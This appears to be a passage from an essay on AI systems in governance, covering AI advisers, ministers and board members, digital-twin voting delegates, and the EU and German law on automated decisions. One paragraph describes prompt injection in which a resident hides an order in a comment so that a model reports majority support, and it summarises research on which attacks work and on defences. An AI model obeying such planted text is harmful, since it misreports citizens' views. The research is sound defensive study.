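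Giving each developer one vote would resemble the City of London's arrangement for businesses, except that a developer's machines would share one vote however many there were. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar for legal responsibility, treating an AI agent and its copies as one collection under one responsible legal person. That is sensible for tools, because someone has to pay for the damage they do, but in voting it would take away the citizen's independence. If the developer cast the vote, the artificial persons would have no say, and if they cast it together, the developer could still dilute each one's share by building more of them. A developer could also register 2,000 subsidiaries and claim a vote for each.

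With a fixed share, copying cannot increase the artificial persons' total vote. If they all voted for the dam, 445 of the 1,000 humans would be enough to pass it. But this rule makes individual votes unequal. Each of the 2,001 would have far less power than a human, whereas a single artificial person that had made no copies would have 111 votes. Copying could also still win an artificial person more of the share. If nine others lived in the town and made no copies, the one that did would control 99.6% of the artificial vote. Fixed shares are also hard to revise. Lebanon divides its parliament equally between Christians and Muslims, and it has not held an official census since 1932, partly because a count could reopen negotiations over that division.

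The town could instead give every separate individual a full vote and limit copying. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an agent's authorisation state in advance whether it may copy itself and how many copies it may make, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to approve each copy. Applying such a limit to citizens would restrict their freedom to reproduce. Few people would accept this for human families, but no human family can produce a majority overnight. The town would also have to set the limit before anyone made the copies, because once the nurse exists and has a life of her own, taking away her vote would wrong her just as it would wrong her patient.

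## Machine judgment in working institutions

No country lets an AI system vote in its elections, but governments and companies have begun to give AI systems titles that only people used to hold, such as cabinet adviser, minister and company director. The titles are a poor guide to what the systems do. Albania's virtual minister mostly helps people with online forms, while an Australian computer program with no such title sent hundreds of thousands of people debt notices that had no legal basis.

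### An adviser in the cabinet

In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the country's cabinet in January 2026. The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions as ministers made them and give technical advice. The plan gave it no vote, so ministers would still make the decisions and answer for them.

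Formally, the adviser only provides evidence, as a town's hydrologist does. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether ministers can set its advice aside in practice, because the constitution keeps cabinet deliberations secret. A council that doubts its hydrologist can hire another, but a minister may find it harder to dismiss an adviser that the prime minister himself brought into cabinet meetings.

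The plan also covers many institutions. If one system advises both the cabinet and a state company, the company's board is unlikely to notice a mistake in the system's advice to the cabinet, because the system would probably make the same mistake when advising the board.

### The Habermas Machine

Drafting a text for other people to adopt can give a machine more influence than advising them. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a drafting system in the journal *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. It works like this:

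1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible statements of what the group thinks.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election, and picks a winner.
5. The people criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and ranks again with their criticisms in hand.

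The experiments involved 5,734 people. In the main comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. The researchers picked the human mediators at random from ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional.

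People can reject the statement, so the machine does not settle anything, but whoever writes a motion has some control over what the vote is about. A system looking for common ground on the dam might propose that the town should "reduce flooding while treating every household fairly". The farmers and the shopkeepers could endorse that and still disagree about whether to build the dam.

The fourth step also requires choosing a counting rule, and as Revel and Pénigaud showed with their seven voters, two reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Here the rankings are themselves a model's guesses, so a model in effect votes on each person's behalf, though only on which draft she will see.

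### A delegate that predicts your vote

Some researchers want such models to do much more. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis at Toulouse, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), studies "digital twins", language models that each represent one citizen's political preferences. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed the general idea in 2018. Voters now choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, partly because few people have time to study every policy. If a twin could study them, citizens could have a say on each one.

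The thesis tests whether a twin can predict what its owner wants. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers compared pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred in each. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of these choices and tested how well they predicted the rest. The models generally did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that someone on the left always picks Lula's proposals and someone on the right always picks Bolsonaro's.

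In the first version of this study, a preprint from May 2024, the predictions were between 69% and 76% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others. The models used, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, were small or are now old, so current models might be more accurate.

A modest difference in the delegates' accuracy between two groups can reverse the result of an election. Suppose that 560 of a town's 1,000 residents want the dam and 440 do not, and that everyone's delegate votes for them. If the delegates are right about 76% of the people on each side, the mistakes partly cancel out, and the dam still wins with about 531 votes. But if they are right about 76% of the opponents and only 69% of the supporters, the dam gets about 492 votes and loses, despite its majority of 120 among the residents. The Brazilian results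 suggest that such differences in accuracy exist.

The twins look more useful for surveys. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of what all participants wanted than the sample alone. According to the preprint, this held when the sample covered less than about 30% to 40% of the participants. A council could use such an estimate as evidence without taking away anyone's vote.

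Better predictions would not solve every problem. A delegate of this kind predicts which side its owner would take on the dam, rather than judging whether the town should build it, and she may not have thought about the question yet. If a geologist then writes to say that the valley floor leaks, she might change her mind, but a delegate trained on last year's answers would vote as before. One could show the delegate the letter and ask how she would respond, but that is harder to predict than her choice between two lines of a party programme. She could also overrule the delegate, if she remembered to check. A file that predicts her votes could also expose her to the kind of pressure that landlords put on tenants before the secret ballot.

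Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A resident might end his comment on the dam with an order to report that most people support it. The same order on a paper ballot would have no effect, because the person counting it only looks for the cross. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis uses data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to examine how the effect of such attacks on a group statement depends on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric. It also tests defences, including a filter for suspicious text and further training. An earlier preprint, which Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues released in 2025, found that attacks worked best on ambiguous statements, and that direct commands and rational-sounding arguments were more effective than emotional language or invented statistics.

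### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and assigned it to remove corruption from public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". In a video he played to parliament, an avatar in traditional dress told members that it was constitutional even if it was not human.

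DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. Instead, it made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that the system had any real part in decisions.

A year after the announcement, little had changed. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency called the project "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They accused its managers of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. The agency's director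 was under house arrest. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella in the alleged rigging.

A court may reject these accusations, but they show the problem with calling a machine incorruptible. Although nobody can bribe Diella, someone could bribe the people who choose its data and instructions. The Athenians' sealed jugs were a better defence against bribery.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned the virtual minister, Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the decrees addressed only the prime minister, so they were not general rules that the court could review in this way. The members also lacked standing to challenge interference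 with powers that were not their own. The court did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses.

In the court's view, Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It is therefore neither a minister nor an official, and the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. This is awkward for the opposition, because the reasons Diella cannot be a minister also mean that it cannot be disqualified from the office. Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026), disagreed and would have struck the provisions down.

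The court's general remarks matter more than the label. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power remains responsible for everything done through the tool. So if Diella ever picks the winner of a tender, the choice will legally be a human official's, even if that official had little to do with it. The court also wants institutions to be able to suspend a system whose data someone may have tampered with. It did not consider whether voters could give a machine powers by changing the constitution.

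In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as promising that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand. This is a considerable retreat from the idea of a minister whose decisions nobody would need to question, and probably a wise one. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, which is a clerk's or adviser's work. Diella is still used mainly on e-Albania, where it handles about 20,000 interactions a day, according to the avatar's video message reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

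### A board member that votes yes

Kazakhstan went further in one respect by letting a machine vote. Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns much of the country's oil, gas and power industry, added an AI system called SKAI to its board of directors in October 2025. The fund called it an independent member with full voting rights. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that by early January it had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items to decide. SKAI produces an opinion on every item and votes accordingly.

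This is a decision role, at least formally. But the fund's own digital director said that SKAI had voted in favour of practically everything, as the other directors had. A vote that always joins a unanimous board never changes a result. Perhaps the proposals were all good, or perhaps SKAI tends to approve whatever managers put in front of it. A few dozen unanimous votes are not enough to tell which. The fund could find out by giving SKAI some obviously bad proposals and seeing whether it votes against them.

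The word "independent" is also doubtful, because a government ministry owns the language model SKAI runs on, and the state owns the fund SKAI is supposed to supervise.

An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether SKAI, an AI, could legally sit on a company's board. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the reply, which the association published in January 2026. Under the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may sit on a board, whoever owns the company. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. If the regulator is right, SKAI's votes had no legal force, though the board's resolutions would presumably have passed without them.

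Samruk-Kazyna's larger plans for AI do not depend on SKAI's board seat. Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ* reports that the company wants AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. Taking part could mean anything from correcting a spreadsheet to choosing where to drill. A company that removed SKAI from its board but let managers approve its recommendations without reading them would obey the law while giving the system more power than it had as a director.

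### Where the law requires a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. When the exception is based on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision, and can contest it.

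The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The court looked at what the score did in practice, which is also the right way to tell whether a machine's output serves as evidence or as a decision.

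Since 2017, German administrative law has let officials issue a fully automated decision if a law permits it and the case leaves them no discretion and no room for assessment. A computer may work out a tax bill by itself when the rules determine the amount, but it may not decide alone whether a farmer deserves an exception. The rule is close to Hobbes's distinction between tasks that have infallible rules and tasks that need judgment, and it reserves the second kind for people.

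The EU's AI Act adds duties for the builders and users of what it calls high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act does not go as far as DW's description, in which a human must sign off every algorithm that influences public administration. It lists particular high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits or helping a judge apply the law, and awarding public contracts is not among them. Albania is also outside the EU, though it hopes to join.

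These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

A right to override the machine is of little use to an official who has 72 seconds for each case. Article 14 covers the danger of trusting a machine too readily, but it cannot give anyone the time or courage to disagree. These rules are better at ensuring that someone is answerable for a decision than that they have judged the case themselves.

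### Candidates with a person's name

Election law is a simpler case, because a person has to file as the candidate. In 2024 Victor Miller filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to leave the city's decisions to VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can hold the office and a chatbot is not one. The county put Miller on the ballot under his own name because he was a qualified voter. OpenAI cut off his access to the first version of the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. In the August primary he won 327 of about 11,000 votes.

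A British businessman, Steve Endacott, stood for Parliament in July 2024 as "AI Steve" and promised to vote the way an AI system and its users told him to. He won 179 votes in Brighton.

Eligibility rules can keep a machine out of office, but they cannot stop an elected person from obeying one. A mayor may follow her party, her husband or an astrologer, and she usually has no legal duty to say which. If Miller had won, he would have signed every order, and voters could have blamed him for it. This would still have differed from electing a machine for a fixed term, because he could have stopped following VIC at any time.

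### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that the idea is more popular than those results indicate. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were opposed.

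Those figures predate ChatGPT, and they are rough because each country's sample was about 250 people. They also don't separate people who admire algorithms from people who are fed up with politicians, since either group might say that an algorithm should have a politician's seat.

In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published a study of perceived legitimacy in which 572 people in Germany read about different ways for the EU to set its budget. They tended to consider the arrangement illegitimate when an algorithm decided alone. When politicians and an algorithm decided together, people rated the process and its likely results about as highly as those of the existing system, although they thought the existing system gave citizens more of a say.

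*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied what political scientists call "losers' consent", when people who did not get their way still accept a decision as fair. The researchers recruited 181 participants online for an experiment on three questions about work: raising the minimum wage, considering race and gender in hiring, and favouring domestic over foreign workers. Some participants first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart that placed each interviewee according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on a figure in the chart to hear that person describe the experiences behind their view. The researchers varied the interview and the chart separately, which made four groups.

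Every participant then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the chart still trusted the decisions more, thought them more legitimate, and considered the other participants more rational and more worthy of respect. They were not consistently more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them, partly because the chart could also make divisions more visible.

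The result is encouraging, but it concerns a machine that introduces people to each other. The decision page reported a majority vote, and participants never had to accept a ruling from an AI system. The study also could not raise anyone's wages, and people may accept losing more readily when the outcome does not affect them.

### Acceptance without a right

The chart improved people's opinion of the process, but the experiment doesn't show that it made the decision more legitimate. Fulay and colleagues had good reasons to expect the chart to help, since Habermas counts hearing why others disagree among the requirements of a fair discussion. If the chart helped because people understood each other better, it may have improved the process as well as their opinion of it. But a questionnaire would record the same rise if the chart had shown moving stories from invented people. Given how well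 AI systems persuade, a council could probably find some display that would make the farmers feel better about losing their land, but this would not change the council's right to take it.

A survey answer is not consent either. A Spaniard who tells a researcher that an algorithm should have a seat in parliament has not authorised it to take one. To do that, she would have to know which algorithm it was, what it could decide and how to remove it, and then choose it in a binding vote.

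People can comply even with a machine that has no authority over them. From 2015 to 2019 Australia's government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had received too much welfare. It divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income, and would send her a debt notice. Recipients then had to prove the debts were wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

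In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated in this way had no legal basis. By then it had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Some had protested, and the government had taken some people's tax refunds, but many had paid. Anyone who measured the system's legitimacy by the number of people who paid would have overestimated it.

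Public rejection is an equally unreliable measure of legitimacy. Losing candidates sometimes persuade millions of people that a fair election was a fraud, but the winner still has the right to govern. A government still has good reason to find out whether people accept a machine's decisions, since widespread refusal can make any system unworkable and complaints may reveal real mistakes, as they did with Robodebt.
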